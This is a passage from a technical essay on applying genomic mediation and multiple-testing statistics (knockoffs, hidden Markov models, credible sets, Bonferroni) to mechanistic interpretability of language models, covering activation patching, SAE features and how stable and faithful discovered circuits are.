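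Since 1 + N₋ is at least 1, R must be at least 1/q. At a target FDR of 0.1, knockoff+ reports at least ten variables or none at all. If a study has only eight real mediators, knockoff+ will usually return an empty list, however strong those mediators are.

### Knockoffs for mediators

Wang and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee than the general one. It holds as the number of mediators grows, if the researcher uses separate data for alpha and beta and the alpha scores are only weakly dependent. Strong dependence is a problem because the alpha step builds each mediator's knockoff separately, so the random signs at correlated sites tend to agree. The method is "model-free" only in that it lets the outcome depend on the mediators in any way. The researcher still has to know the mediators' distribution well enough to copy it.

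In simulations with 1,000 people and a target FDR of 20%, the knockoff method controlled the FDR without splitting the data. A method that tests mediators one at a time failed to control it as soon as the mediators were correlated. The knockoff method had its biggest advantage when the outcome depended only on products of pairs of mediators. It found 75% to 87% of these pairs, with an FDR of 8% to 12%, while no other method found more than 17%. When the effects were linear, several older methods did about as well as the knockoff method.

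The researchers applied the method to 555 brain measurements from 1,097 people with mild cognitive impairment, to see which might explain differences between men and women in cognitive decline. With a lasso as the outcome model, the method selected hippocampus and amygdala volumes for all three cognitive tests. Earlier research had linked both to Alzheimer's disease. Each of the three lists had five measurements, the fewest knockoff+ can report at a target of 20%, so a slightly weaker signal might have left the lists empty.

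### Using the order of sites along the genome

Correlation can also be useful if real effects cluster along the genome, because a site's neighbours then help show whether it has a real effect. *Testing composite null hypotheses with high-dimensional dependent data* (Lyu, Zhang and Cao, 2024) uses a hidden Markov model with four states, one for each combination of present and absent effects. The probability of each state at a site depends only on the state at the previous site. The paper's method, CoHiM, estimates these transition probabilities and then uses the p-values at all the sites to calculate how likely each site is to be a null. It turns the null probabilities into a list of discoveries in the same way as MLFDR.

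In simulations with 10,000 sites, CoHiM kept to its 5% target and had more power than nearly all of the ten or so alternatives. The one method with more power, an older hidden Markov model, did not keep to the target. But in these simulations only the real effects were clustered, and the noise was independent from site to site, as CoHiM assumes. The simulations therefore don't test how CoHiM performs when the noise is correlated too, as it is in genetic data.

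Lyu and colleagues tried CoHiM on replication, which has the same composite null as mediation. They searched 118,364 genetic variants for ones linked to type 2 diabetes in both men and women. At an FDR of 0.00001, CoHiM reported 1,604 variants and MaxP reported 176. One variant that only CoHiM reported, in the gene NOTCH2, had modest p-values of 0.028 in men and 0.015 in women. CoHiM gave it a null probability of 0.00004, mostly because of its neighbours. The neighbours may well show that something in that region matters, but they are weak evidence for that particular variant.

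### Reporting groups

CoHiM also found less than its longer list suggests. It reported 646 variants that no other method did, and 616 of those belong to only 77 genes. Many are probably just correlated with the same few causes.

Geneticists deal with this through fine-mapping, which reports a credible set, the smallest group of variants that has, say, a 95% probability of containing the causal one. The simplest form assumes that exactly one measured variant in a correlated group has an effect and that all are equally likely beforehand. In a large study, the probability that variant j is the causal one is then roughly proportional to exp(z_j² / 2), where z_j is its z-score when tested alone.

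If the correlation between A and B were 0.98 in the earlier example, where only A affects the lungs, the z-scores for beta with 500 people would be about 8.9 for A and 8.7 for B. These scores give A an 86% probability of being the one with the effect and B 14%. The 95% credible set therefore contains both, which preserves the finding that at least one of them affects the lungs and shows that the data can't confidently separate them. A joint regression would probably report neither, because the correlation makes A's standard error five times as large and cuts its z-score to about 1.8.

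For mediation, the exposure must also affect the site responsible, so the researcher still has to test the exposure's effect (alpha) on each member of the set. Groups would help knockoffs too, since a group's knockoffs need not resemble its individual members so closely, and Wang and colleagues suggest this as future work. But a group doesn't show the direction of causation inside it. If B acts on the lungs only by changing A, a credible set based on the outcome regression still identifies A, and the researcher would need an experiment that alters B to discover B's role.

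## Which of these statistical methods apply to a neural network?

Corrections for multiple testing are easy to apply to neural networks, because they need only a valid p-value for each component. The genomic methods for computing that p-value apply less well, because they are designed for geneticists, who have to infer the indirect effect from separate estimates of alpha and beta. A researcher using activation patching can measure the indirect effect on every pair of prompts.

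### Matching the terms

| Role | Genomic study | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Smoking | The change from the original prompt to the altered one |
| Mediator | Methylation at one CpG site | The activation of one component |
| Outcome | Lung function | A measure of the output, such as the preference for "are" over "is" |
| Unit of observation | A person | A pair of prompts |
| Alpha | Change in methylation per unit of smoking | Change in activation, δ |
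| Beta | Change in lung function per unit of methylation, with smoking held fixed | Gradient of the output measure, g |
| Target | Average indirect effect in the population | Average indirect effect over all prompt pairs of that kind |

The last row comes from *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026), which defines a component's importance as its expected indirect effect over a distribution of prompt pairs. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) also treats patching results as averages over a population of tests. A claim about a component is therefore incomplete until the researcher says which prompts and interventions it covers.

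Attribution patching multiplies δ by g, so a feature can fail in the same three ways as a CpG site. For example, three kinds of feature should score zero on the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers". A feature that detects plural nouns and that no later layer uses has a nonzero δ, but its g is zero. A feature that promotes "are" after the word "you" has a nonzero g, but its δ is zero because neither prompt contains "you". For a chemistry feature, both are probably zero.

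Alpha and beta match their network counterparts, δ and g, less closely than the other terms do. In a genomic study, regression estimates a single alpha and a single beta from all participants, and nobody can observe one person's alpha. In a network, the researcher can measure δ and g for each pair of prompts.

### What the experimenter controls

Hidden common causes of the mediator and the outcome are the main worry in human studies. *Experimental designs for identifying causal mechanisms* (Imai, Tingley and Yamamoto, 2013) shows that, because of them, an experiment that randomises only the exposure can never rule out an average indirect effect of zero when the mediator and outcome are both yes-or-no variables, however many people take part.

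They also describe a crossover design that solves the problem under certain conditions:

1. Give each person one of the two exposures at random, and record the mediator and the outcome.
2. Give the same person the other exposure while holding the mediator at its recorded value, and record the outcome again.

This works if the first round doesn't influence the second, and if setting the mediator to a value has the same effect as that value arising naturally. Both conditions are hard to meet when the subjects are people. In *The Product and Difference Fallacies for Indirect Effects*, Glynn (2012) calls indirect effects inherently unidentifiable, even where randomised experiments are possible.

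Activation patching is essentially the crossover design, and a network with fixed weights meets the first condition exactly, because nothing carries over from one run to the next. Patching also identifies bystander features, because overwriting one leaves the output the same. That test wasn't possible in the smoking example, where site B looked like a mediator because it rose and fell with site A and nobody could change B alone.

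The second condition can fail in a network. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which the patched direction combines a part that varies with the concept but has no connection to the output with a part that could affect the output but is normally dormant.

For example, suppose the altered prompt raises the disconnected part by 1 and leaves the dormant part unchanged, and that each unit of the dormant part adds 1 to the output. Neither part is a mediator, but patching along the diagonal between them moves each part by 0.5, which raises the output by 0.5. The two partial nulls together look like a mediator, and because the effect is the same on every prompt, no significance test would rule out this false positive.

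Ordinary confounding also returns if the researcher doesn't intervene. Many searches rank SAE features by how closely their activations follow a behaviour across ordinary prompts. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, examined such a search in four models. They selected features with an importance test that allows for correlated features, and applied Benjamini–Hochberg. They then compared two predictions of how changing a feature would affect the output, one from a linear regression of the output on the feature's activation and the other from the gradient.

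The gradient was typically 3% to 5% of the size of the regression coefficient, and the effects of small interventions on the features matched the gradient. When switching off a single feature caused a change, the gradient predicted the direction of that change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the regression.

Part of this gap arises because the regression used activations only at the last token, where many of the features are never active. Regressions that averaged activations over all positions did better but still overstated the effects. Benjamini–Hochberg did not correct this overstatement, because it controls only for chance associations.

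### When averages mislead

Genomic tests look for an average alpha and an average beta. Applied to a network, they can give the wrong answer even with unlimited prompts, because

average of (α × β) = (average α) × (average β) + covariance of α and β

*Conceptualizing and Testing Random Indirect Effects and Moderated Mediation in Multilevel Models* (Bauer, Preacher and Gil, 2006) uses this identity for data in which both links differ from person to person. The identity holds for any distributions of alpha and beta. The illustrative numbers below show how the covariance can hide an effect, make one appear or reverse its sign. In each row, half the prompt pairs have the first combination of alpha and beta and half have the second.

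| Result | First half: α, β | Second half: α, β | Product of the averages | True average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect missed | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect invented | 2, 0 | 0, 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sign reversed | 3, −1 | −1, 3 | 1 | −3 |

The first row could easily arise by accident. Suppose half the pairs change "The teacher" to "The teachers", the other half do the reverse, and the outcome is the preference for the verb that fits the altered prompt. In the first half, a feature for plural subjects becomes more active and favours the right verb. In the second half, it favours the wrong verb but becomes less active, which also increases the outcome. The feature's change therefore increases the outcome on every pair, yet its average activation change and average gradient are both zero.

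The covariance is especially important for SAE features because they are rarely active. For example, a feature might be active on 1% of prompts, with a strength of 10, and have a gradient of 0.5 on those prompts and zero elsewhere. Its average activation is 0.1 and its average gradient is 0.005, so their product is 0.0005. The true average effect of switching the feature off has a size of 0.05, a hundred times as large. Guo and colleagues found that the covariance outweighed the product of the averages for a substantial share of the features they selected.

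Attribution patching avoids this error if the researcher multiplies δ by g on each pair before averaging. A version of HDMT with separate p-values for the average δ and the average g would not avoid it. This version would also break HDMT's assumption that the errors in alpha and beta are independent, because both averages come from the same prompts. Among a million features with neither effect, about one would have both p-values below 0.001 if the errors were independent, compared with about a thousand if they were perfectly correlated.

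### Testing the patched effect directly

A simpler approach is to test the indirect effect itself. The researcher patches one component on n pairs of prompts, which gives n measured effects, and computes

t = average effect / (standard deviation / √n)

A feature has zero effect on every pair if it doesn't respond to the exposure or if the output doesn't depend on it. The null hypothesis is that the average effect is zero, so we don't need to estimate how common each kind of non-mediator is. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) reports patching results as average effects. Across 1,000 pairs, disabling the 26 attention heads of a known GPT-2 circuit lowered the model's preference for the correct name by 4.75 ± 0.14 (95% confidence interval).

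The same calculation works on attribution scores, but the p-value then refers to the average estimate, including any bias that curvature has given it.

The researcher also has to choose whether to put the altered activation into a run on the original prompt or the original activation into a run on the altered prompt. This choice can change the result. If the output changes only when both the component and the rest of the model carry the altered information, altering the component alone has no effect, but restoring it in the altered run removes the whole effect.

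Vaidvanathan and colleagues ranked GPT-2 small's attention heads both ways. The two rankings correlated at 0.996 for verb agreement, where the two prompts differ by one word. For indirect objects, where no name occurs twice in the altered prompts, they correlated at 0.51, and at 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A p-value for one version is therefore weak evidence about the other, at least when the prompts differ a lot.

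Data is also more plentiful than in genomics. Nearly every active feature probably affects the output a little, so with enough prompts almost all would be statistically significant. It makes more sense to test whether the average effect exceeds some minimum. For a minimum of 0.1, the cutoff that Marks and colleagues typically used, the researcher subtracts 0.1 from a positive average before dividing by the standard error.

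### A search over a million features

The composite null still matters in searches that measure only one of the two links. Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher searches 1,000,000 features. Of these, 100 are real mediators, 9,000 respond to the exposure but don't affect the output, 900 affect the output but don't respond to the exposure, and 990,000 do neither.

The researcher first tests whether each feature's activation changes, with 90% power and a p-value threshold of 0.00001. The researcher then tests whether the features that pass affect the output, with 90% power and a threshold of 0.001.

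| Kind of feature | At the start | After the activation test | After the output test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither link | 990,000 | 10 | 0 |
| Responds to the exposure only | 9,000 | 8,100 | 8 |
| Affects the output only | 900 | 0 | 0 |
| Real mediator | 100 | 90 | 81 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 8,200 | 89 |

Of the 8,200 features that pass the activation test, 99% are false candidates, although only about ten passed by chance. A stricter threshold wouldn't help much, because the other 8,100 false candidates really do respond to the exposure. The 43 features that separated concealment from confession came from this kind of comparison, so their passing a Bonferroni correction is no evidence that any of them affects the model's output.

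The output test cuts the share of false discoveries to about 9%. Running the two tests in the opposite order would leave 81 real features and about one false one, but only because this example has ten times as many features that merely respond as features that merely affect the output. Nobody knows the true proportions for a behaviour such as deception.

Testing the patched effect of all million features directly, with 90% power and a threshold of 0.00001, would give 90 real features and 10 false ones, about as good as the two-step search. The difficulty is the compute required, which depends on how many prompts each test needs.

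### How many prompts?

With a million tests, Bonferroni requires a p-value of 0.00000005, which corresponds to a z-score of 5.45. A feature has a 50% chance of passing when its expected z-score is exactly that, so

n = (5.45 × standard deviation / mean)²

For 90% power, 6.73 replaces 5.45. These figures assume that the average effect is normally distributed:

| Standard deviation / mean | Prompt pairs for 50% power | Prompt pairs for 90% power |
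|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 |
| 5 | 740 | 1,130 |
| 10 | 3,000 | 4,500 |

In practice, 30 pairs are too few. The standard deviation estimated from so few pairs is uncertain, and Student's t-test, which accounts for this, needs about 45 pairs for 50% power.

Méloux and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was about half the mean for the exact effects of connections, and often larger than the mean for attribution estimates. The effects of rarely active features vary much more. For example, if a feature is active on only 1% of prompts and has the same effect each time, the standard deviation of its effect across all prompts is about ten times the mean.

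Patching a million features takes about 30 million passes with 30 pairs and 740 million with 740 pairs, plus a small number of unpatched runs. At a thousand passes a second, that is about eight hours or nearly nine days. It takes far less compute to choose 1,000 candidates by attribution patching and then patch only those, on new prompts. The Bonferroni threshold then drops to a z-score of 4.06, so about 410 pairs are enough instead of 740, and the patching takes about seven minutes. But a real mediator with a poor attribution score will never be patched.

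All of this assumes that prompts are independent. Researchers often generate prompts by putting different names into a few templates. Bauer and colleagues warn that observations from the same group tend to be correlated, which makes ordinary tests unreliable. Suppose 740 prompts come from 20 templates, with 37 prompts each, and effects within a template have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of the average is then 1 + 36 × 0.2 = 8.2 times as large as it would be if the prompts were independent, so the 740 prompts estimate the average only about as precisely as 90 independent ones would.

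### Why extreme p-values are unreliable

A p-value of 0.00000005 depends on the far tail of the distribution of t, where the normal approximation is at its worst. How bad it is depends on skewness, a measure of how lopsided the individual effects are. Fan, Hall and Yao, in *To how many simultaneous hypothesis tests ...*, worked out the error for large samples. If the effects have skewness κ and the threshold corresponds to a z-score of z, the actual false positive rate is roughly the intended rate times

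(eᵘ + e⁻ᵘ) / 2, where u = κz³ / (3√n)

The cube of z makes strict thresholds much more fragile than loose ones. For 740 prompts and a skewness of 2, which is that of an exponential distribution, the formula gives:

| p-value threshold | False positives, as a multiple of the intended rate |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.4 |
| 0.00005 (1,000 tests) | 2.7 |
| 0.00000005 (1,000,000 tests) | 26 |

Getting within 10% of the intended rate at the strictest threshold would take about 59,000 prompts, which is another reason to test a short list.

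SAE features are often far more skewed than this. Mean ablation replaces a feature's activation with its average. If a feature is active on 1% of prompts, with a strength of 1, its average is 0.01. Mean ablation then raises the activation by 0.01 on 99% of prompts and lowers it by 0.99 on the rest. If the output responds to the feature at a constant rate, these changes cancel and the average effect is exactly zero.

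A sample of 740 prompts should include about seven on which the feature is active, but about 0.5% of samples include one or none. In those samples, nearly every measured effect is small and in the same direction, and the absolute value of t is at least 6.4, which passes the Bonferroni threshold. The feature is therefore a false positive about 100,000 times as often as it should be. If 10,000 of the million features were like this, about 50 would pass.

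Sparse activity can also make real effects impossible to detect. If a feature affects the output on only k of the sampled prompts, t can't be much larger than √k. A feature therefore has to be active on about 30 prompts to pass the threshold for a million tests, however strong its effect is. A feature that is active on 1% of prompts would almost never pass in a sample of 740.

Resampling methods solve only part of the problem. The bootstrap estimates the distribution of t by repeatedly resampling the observed data. Fan and colleagues show that it stays accurate for far more tests than the normal approximation does. The normal approximation requires the logarithm of the number of tests to grow more slowly than the cube root of n, while the bootstrap requires only that it grow more slowly than √n. But if the original sample contains no prompts that activate the feature, the resamples won't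 contain any either.

A test that randomly flips the signs of the effects doesn't help with mean ablation either, because it assumes that a useless feature's effects are symmetric around zero. If a feature has no effect on the prompts where it is inactive, the test also needs at least 26 prompts where the feature is active to reach a p-value of 0.00000005.

A better remedy is to collect more prompts on which the feature is active. Suppose the researcher tests 300 active and 300 inactive prompts, and the feature is active on 1% of prompts in ordinary use. Weighting the average effects in the two groups by 0.01 and 0.99 gives an estimate of the overall effect that doesn't depend on whether a few rare prompts happened to be in the sample. But each feature needs its own set of prompts, so this is practical only for a short list of features.

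## How much do the discovered mechanisms depend on the sample and the analyst's choices?

Most circuit searches report no p-values, so researchers check a circuit by repeating the search on other data or with other settings. The results often differ, sometimes almost completely. These comparisons are hard to interpret because a real component can drop out when the sample changes, and a useless one can appear every time.

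### Repeating the search on other prompts

The Jaccard index measures how much two circuits overlap. It is the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them, so identical circuits score 1 and circuits with no shared edges score 0. Two circuits of 100 edges each that share 72 have an index of 72 / 128, or 0.56.

Méloux and colleagues searched for circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B, using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, verb agreement and "greater than", in which the prompt gives a time span such as 1732 to 17__ and the model should continue with a number above 32. For the bootstrap, they drew 100 datasets at random from the original prompts, with repeats allowed, and ran the whole search on each. They also ran it on new datasets and on paraphrased prompts. The table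 gives the average Jaccard index between circuits.

| Task | Model | Bootstrap | New data | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Greater than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Indirect object | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
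| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | not tested |
| Verb agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | not tested |
| Average | | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average index over at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. They describe this minimum as tentative and leave a principled threshold to wider discussion. Only the GPT-2 small circuit for verb agreement meets it here.

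The gap between the bootstrap and new data is odd, because the bootstrap imitates drawing a new sample of the same size and should give similar overlaps. The circuits also differed in quality. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, the circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 66% of prompts in the bootstrap runs but 15% in the runs with new data. Something besides the resampling, perhaps the number of prompts, probably differed between the two sets of runs, so 0.56 may exaggerate the effect of sampling alone.

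### Why small changes in scores change the list

The coefficient of variation is the ratio of an effect's standard deviation across prompts to the size of its average. It was about 0.5 for exact edge effects in GPT-2 small and often above 1 for attribution patching. Méloux and colleagues could run the exact calculation only for GPT-2 small, on two tasks.

Averaging over prompts reduces the noise, so neither figure is alarming by itself, but with a sharp cutoff the remaining noise can change which components are selected. Suppose a component's true average effect is 10% above the cutoff and is estimated from 100 prompts. With a coefficient of variation of 0.5, the component is selected in about 97% of samples. With a coefficient of 1, it is selected in about 82%, and two independent samples disagree about it 30% of the time. Components far above the cutoff are selected reliably, so the stability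 of a circuit depends largely on how many components lie close to the cutoff.

Méloux and colleagues collected 330 circuits for the greater-than task in GPT-2 small while varying the data and the settings. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit, so the searches were far from random. But just seven edges appeared in more than 80% of the circuits.

Better scoring can remove some of the instability. Integrated gradients multiply the average gradient by the total change in the activation, which is accurate only if the activation changes evenly as the input moves from one prompt to the other. Suppose the activation rises by 0.9 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 1, and by 0.1 in the second half, where the gradient is 5. If the outcome depends on nothing else, it rises by 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4. Integrated gradients multiply the total change of 1 by the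 average gradient of 3, which gives 3.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose an alternative, CEAP, which multiplies each step's gradient by the change in that step, giving 1.4. They tested it on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models. For each task, they drew four separate samples of 1,000 from about 10,000 prompts and compared the resulting circuits. CEAP's circuits overlapped across samples about as much as those from integrated gradients, and often more.

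### One task, several circuits

More accurate scores don't help if the model handles different prompts in different ways. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The prompts came from templates such as "The [noun] from the [nouns]" and "The [nouns] that the [noun]". The templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially but shared almost no edges with circuits from the other group.

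An edge's average effect over mixed templates then depends on the mixture. If an edge has an effect of 0.3 in one template and none in the others, its average is 0.06 when that template makes up 20% of the prompts and 0.12 when it makes up 40%. With a cutoff of 0.1, the circuit includes the edge only in the second case. If paraphrasing leaves the mixture of templates about the same, the average also stays about the same, which may also explain how paraphrased datasets can give similar circuits in Méloux and colleagues' study.

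These differences matter for controlling a model because a circuit can have opposite effects on different prompts. In one case, a circuit promoted plural verbs on one prompt but singular verbs when Wu and colleagues patched it on another. A circuit for deception found in one kind of scenario could likewise have the opposite effect in another.

They also tested models that other researchers had trained with few nonzero weights, in the hope that such models would use one circuit per task. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in the sparser models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The sparser models may just have reused the same components for unrelated purposes.

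### The analyst's settings

Changing the settings can alter a circuit more than changing the prompts does. Méloux and colleagues tried seven configurations on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and compared each circuit with the median circuit of the seven. One configuration took the median of the scores instead of their sum and also replaced activations differently. On the greater-than task, its circuit and the median circuit had a Jaccard index of 0.086, since they shared three edges out of 35 distinct ones. One of the two circuits had 10 edges and the other had 28. Both gave a different answer from the full model on about 20% of prompts, so neither was clearly better.

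On indirect objects, the lowest index was 0.071, or one shared edge out of 14. This figure is less informative because all seven circuits gave a different output from the model on at least 69% of prompts, and there is little reason to expect circuits that match the model so poorly to resemble each other.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran a much larger comparison, with the analysis plan fixed in advance. The comparison tested whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation of a model under the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk AI systems. Mahale combined published options for the scoring method, the replacement activations, the altered prompts, the evaluation metric, the size threshold, the prompt format and the random sample of prompts to produce 15,840 analyses of how GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects. Of these, 7,561 produced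 a circuit. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a statement about where in the model the behaviour lay and how many components it involved.

Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73% of the time. The most common statement, from 41% of the analyses, was that the behaviour is spread over many components in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it is in a few components in the late layers. The average Jaccard index was 0.14, and the median was 0.04.

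Circuit size explains a good part of this disagreement. The analyses produced 2,492 circuits of 10 edges and 2,067 of 10,000 edges. A circuit of 10 edges can't have an index above 0.001 with one of 10,000, and such pairs make up 18% of all comparisons. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38% of the time, so the searches did find something. But two analysts would still disagree fairly often about which layers were responsible.

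No single choice accounts for the rest. Fixing the evaluation metric, the most influential choice, lowered the original 73% only to 59%. Fixing the sample of prompts barely changed it, but the sample may still matter, because varying it can add little if the other choices already scramble the statements. The study also covers one small model and one task, and the threshold rule discarded 52% of the analyses, very unevenly across metrics.

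### The choice of features

When the components are SAE features, the analyst has also chosen an SAE. Many SAEs use a TopK rule, which scores every feature, keeps the k highest and sets the rest to zero. For example, the public SAEs for Pythia-70M keep 16 of 32,768 features at each token. A tiny change in a feature's score can therefore switch it on or off.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, Li (2026) found that switching off one feature changed which features were active in the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, across five pairs of SAEs on neighbouring layers. The features that entered or left accounted for most of the resulting change. A standard attribution graph misses them because it assumes that the same features stay active. On one Pythia-70M pair, the typical error in its predictions was 74% of the size of the true change. The error fell to 12%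 when Li used the predicted scores to choose the active features again.

Li then trained SAEs from six random starting points on the same two layers. Only 20% of the directions in one SAE matched a single direction in another, so a feature that one team names may have no counterpart in another team's SAE. Combinations of several features matched better, and Li could use them to reconstruct 85% of one SAE's graph from another's, measured by squared size. That figure fell to 47% when the second graph included only its own active features, as published graphs do. Restoring the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cutoff recovered 73% of the loss. Two such graphs can therefore look much more different than the calculations they describe.

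The standard graph's typical error also depends on the type of SAE. It was only 7.5% in an SAE that keeps every feature with a positive score, where features switch on gradually instead of jumping.

Predicting the features well also did not guarantee predicting the model well. On verb agreement, Li inserted the predicted features into the model and measured how accurately they reproduced the change in its preference between the two verb forms. The improved graph's average error was 0.285, worse than the standard graph's 0.146 and the 0.237 from predicting no change. Features that become active or inactive exaggerate the change in the activations. In the real model, a change in the SAE's reconstruction error cancels the excess, but Li's test held that error fixed.

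### Different circuits that do the same work

Low overlap would be less worrying if the differing edges were interchangeable. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task, in which the model reads a random sequence such as "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with "D". The task is the same whether the words are rare or common, so the researchers searched for circuits at four levels of word frequency, plus a mixed set, with three samples each. This gave 75 circuits across five Pythia models.

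The average index between circuits for different word-frequency levels ranged from 0.37 in the largest model to 0.76 in the smallest. It was only 0.01 to 0.03 higher between circuits from different samples at the same level. Judging by circuit structure alone, the models seemed to process rare and common words somewhat differently.

To see whether the differences mattered, the researchers started with the edges that appeared at all five settings, added those that appeared at only one, and measured how much accuracy improved at that setting and at the other four. The improvement at the other settings was 81% to 97% as large as at that one. In every model except the smallest, the edges found at three or more of the five settings recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance.

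To check whether their interchangeability test could detect different mechanisms, Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy from the prompt or recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, removing groups of components confirmed that the two rules used different parts. The index was 0.79 between circuits for the same rule and 0.21 between circuits for different rules. Edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect different mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

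Whether the unstable edges in the copying task are false discoveries depends on what is claimed about them. Adding them raised accuracy by 12 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, while adding the same number of random edges raised it by only 1 to 3. So the claim that a given edge contributes to copying may well be true, but the claim that it handles rare words is false.

Mahale disputes that this explains the low overlap on indirect objects. Circuits that do the same work should succeed on the same prompts, but these agreed almost exactly as often as chance would predict given their accuracy (Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). However, the smallest circuits were right on only about half of the prompts, so many of them barely performed the task. Also, Bayat Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the search method fixed for their main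 comparison, while Mahale changed the method. It is plausible that repeated runs of one good search return interchangeable circuits and that different searches often don't.

### Choosing circuits by faithfulness

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that faithfulness often fails to rank circuits correctly. When a search can return many circuits, keeping the most faithful one is therefore an unreliable way to choose among them.

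They compared pairs of circuits with the same number of components. For each circuit, they used 100 prompts to measure faithfulness, meaning how close its output probabilities were to the full model's. On 100 other prompts, they measured how often it gave the same answer as the full model (or, on the greater-than task, a correct one). They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts. Measuring faithfulness requires replacing the activations of everything outside the circuit, and they tried activations from other prompts, average activations and zeros. The performance test always used activations from other prompts.

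The table shows results for circuits that four search methods found on four language-model tasks. Each cell gives the share of misranked pairs, then the average performance lost in those pairs, in percentage points.

| Search method | Other prompts | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9%, 1.8 | 23.1%, 2.6 | 44.1%, 4.1 |
| The same with integrated gradients | 24.4%, 1.1 | 46.2%, 1.5 | 37.6%, 1.4 |
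| ACDC | 20.6%, 0.9 | 25.2%, 1.3 | 39.9%, 1.4 |
| Edge-SP, which learns which edges to keep | 13.2%, 2.0 | 18.8%, 4.3 | 42.9%, 11.8 |

Choosing at random would misrank at most 50% of pairs. Ties count in the total but not as errors, so the error rate among untied pairs is higher than the table shows.

Chance differences between the two sets of prompts could produce many of the small reversals in the first column, since a loss of one or two points means a different answer on only one or two prompts in a hundred. When Geng and colleagues made circuits by editing known ones, only 333 of 2,879 misranked pairs in the language models lost five points or more under replacement from other prompts, compared with 10,607 of 16,234 under replacement with zeros. In one artificial model with a known mechanism, scoring with zeros misranked 72% of the comparisons between the true circuit and an edited one,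 with an average loss of 61 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute the misrankings to the replacements, which give the components inside a circuit unfamiliar inputs. A circuit can then score well because it tolerates those inputs. To test this, they restored some of the full model's signals outside the circuits for 100 persistent misrankings. In 96 cases, at least one of up to 50 attempted restorations corrected the ranking, and the correction held on new prompts. This is good evidence that the ranking depends on the surrounding signals. It doesn't provide a better way to score circuits, because the restored signals may supply information that the circuit couldn't compute alone.

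Faithfulness is also a weak criterion because the usual score is a ratio, which can become very large when the full model's effect is tiny. Wu and colleagues found that on one prompt the score was within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1 for a circuit with 31 edges, but about 80 away from it for a larger circuit. If the full model's preference moves by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.81, the ratio is 81, although neither change is large. Comparing the average effects over many prompts avoids most of this problem.

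The score also depends on which connections the evaluation keeps. Some evaluations keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raised the apparent accuracy of their shared edges by 22 to 85 percentage points.

### Stable, faithful and true

A finding is stable if another sample or another reasonable analysis produces it too. A circuit is faithful if it reproduces the full model's output when the researcher replaces the rest of the model. A claim about a component is true if the component has the claimed effect when the model runs normally. Researchers often treat evidence for one of these properties as evidence for the others.

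Two searches can return different lists even when neither list contains a false discovery. Suppose 200 components have equally large real effects and each search keeps the top 100. Which ones make the list depends on noise, so the two lists will share about 50 components and have a Jaccard index of 50 / 150, or 0.33.

False findings can be stable. If attribution patching overestimates a component's effect on every prompt, the component will appear in every repeat. The bootstrap also can't reliably expose chance findings, because every resample comes from the same prompts. If a component with no real effect gets a z-score of 4 by chance and the cutoff is 3.1, it will pass the cutoff again in about 82% of bootstrap samples, but in only about one in a thousand fresh samples.

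A faithful circuit can still reach the right answers by a different route from the full model's. Even with unlimited data, more than one explanation may fit equally well. This problem is called non-identifiability, and Méloux and colleagues distinguish it from instability.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the edges that appear in most of them. When the searches use independent prompts, this removes most chance findings. If a useless component has a 1% chance of passing one search, it has about a 0.03% chance of passing at least two of three, so a million useless components would produce about 300 false findings instead of 10,000. This calculation assumes that errors are independent between runs, and a majority vote alone does not guarantee an error rate.

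## What should a discovered mechanism be compared with?

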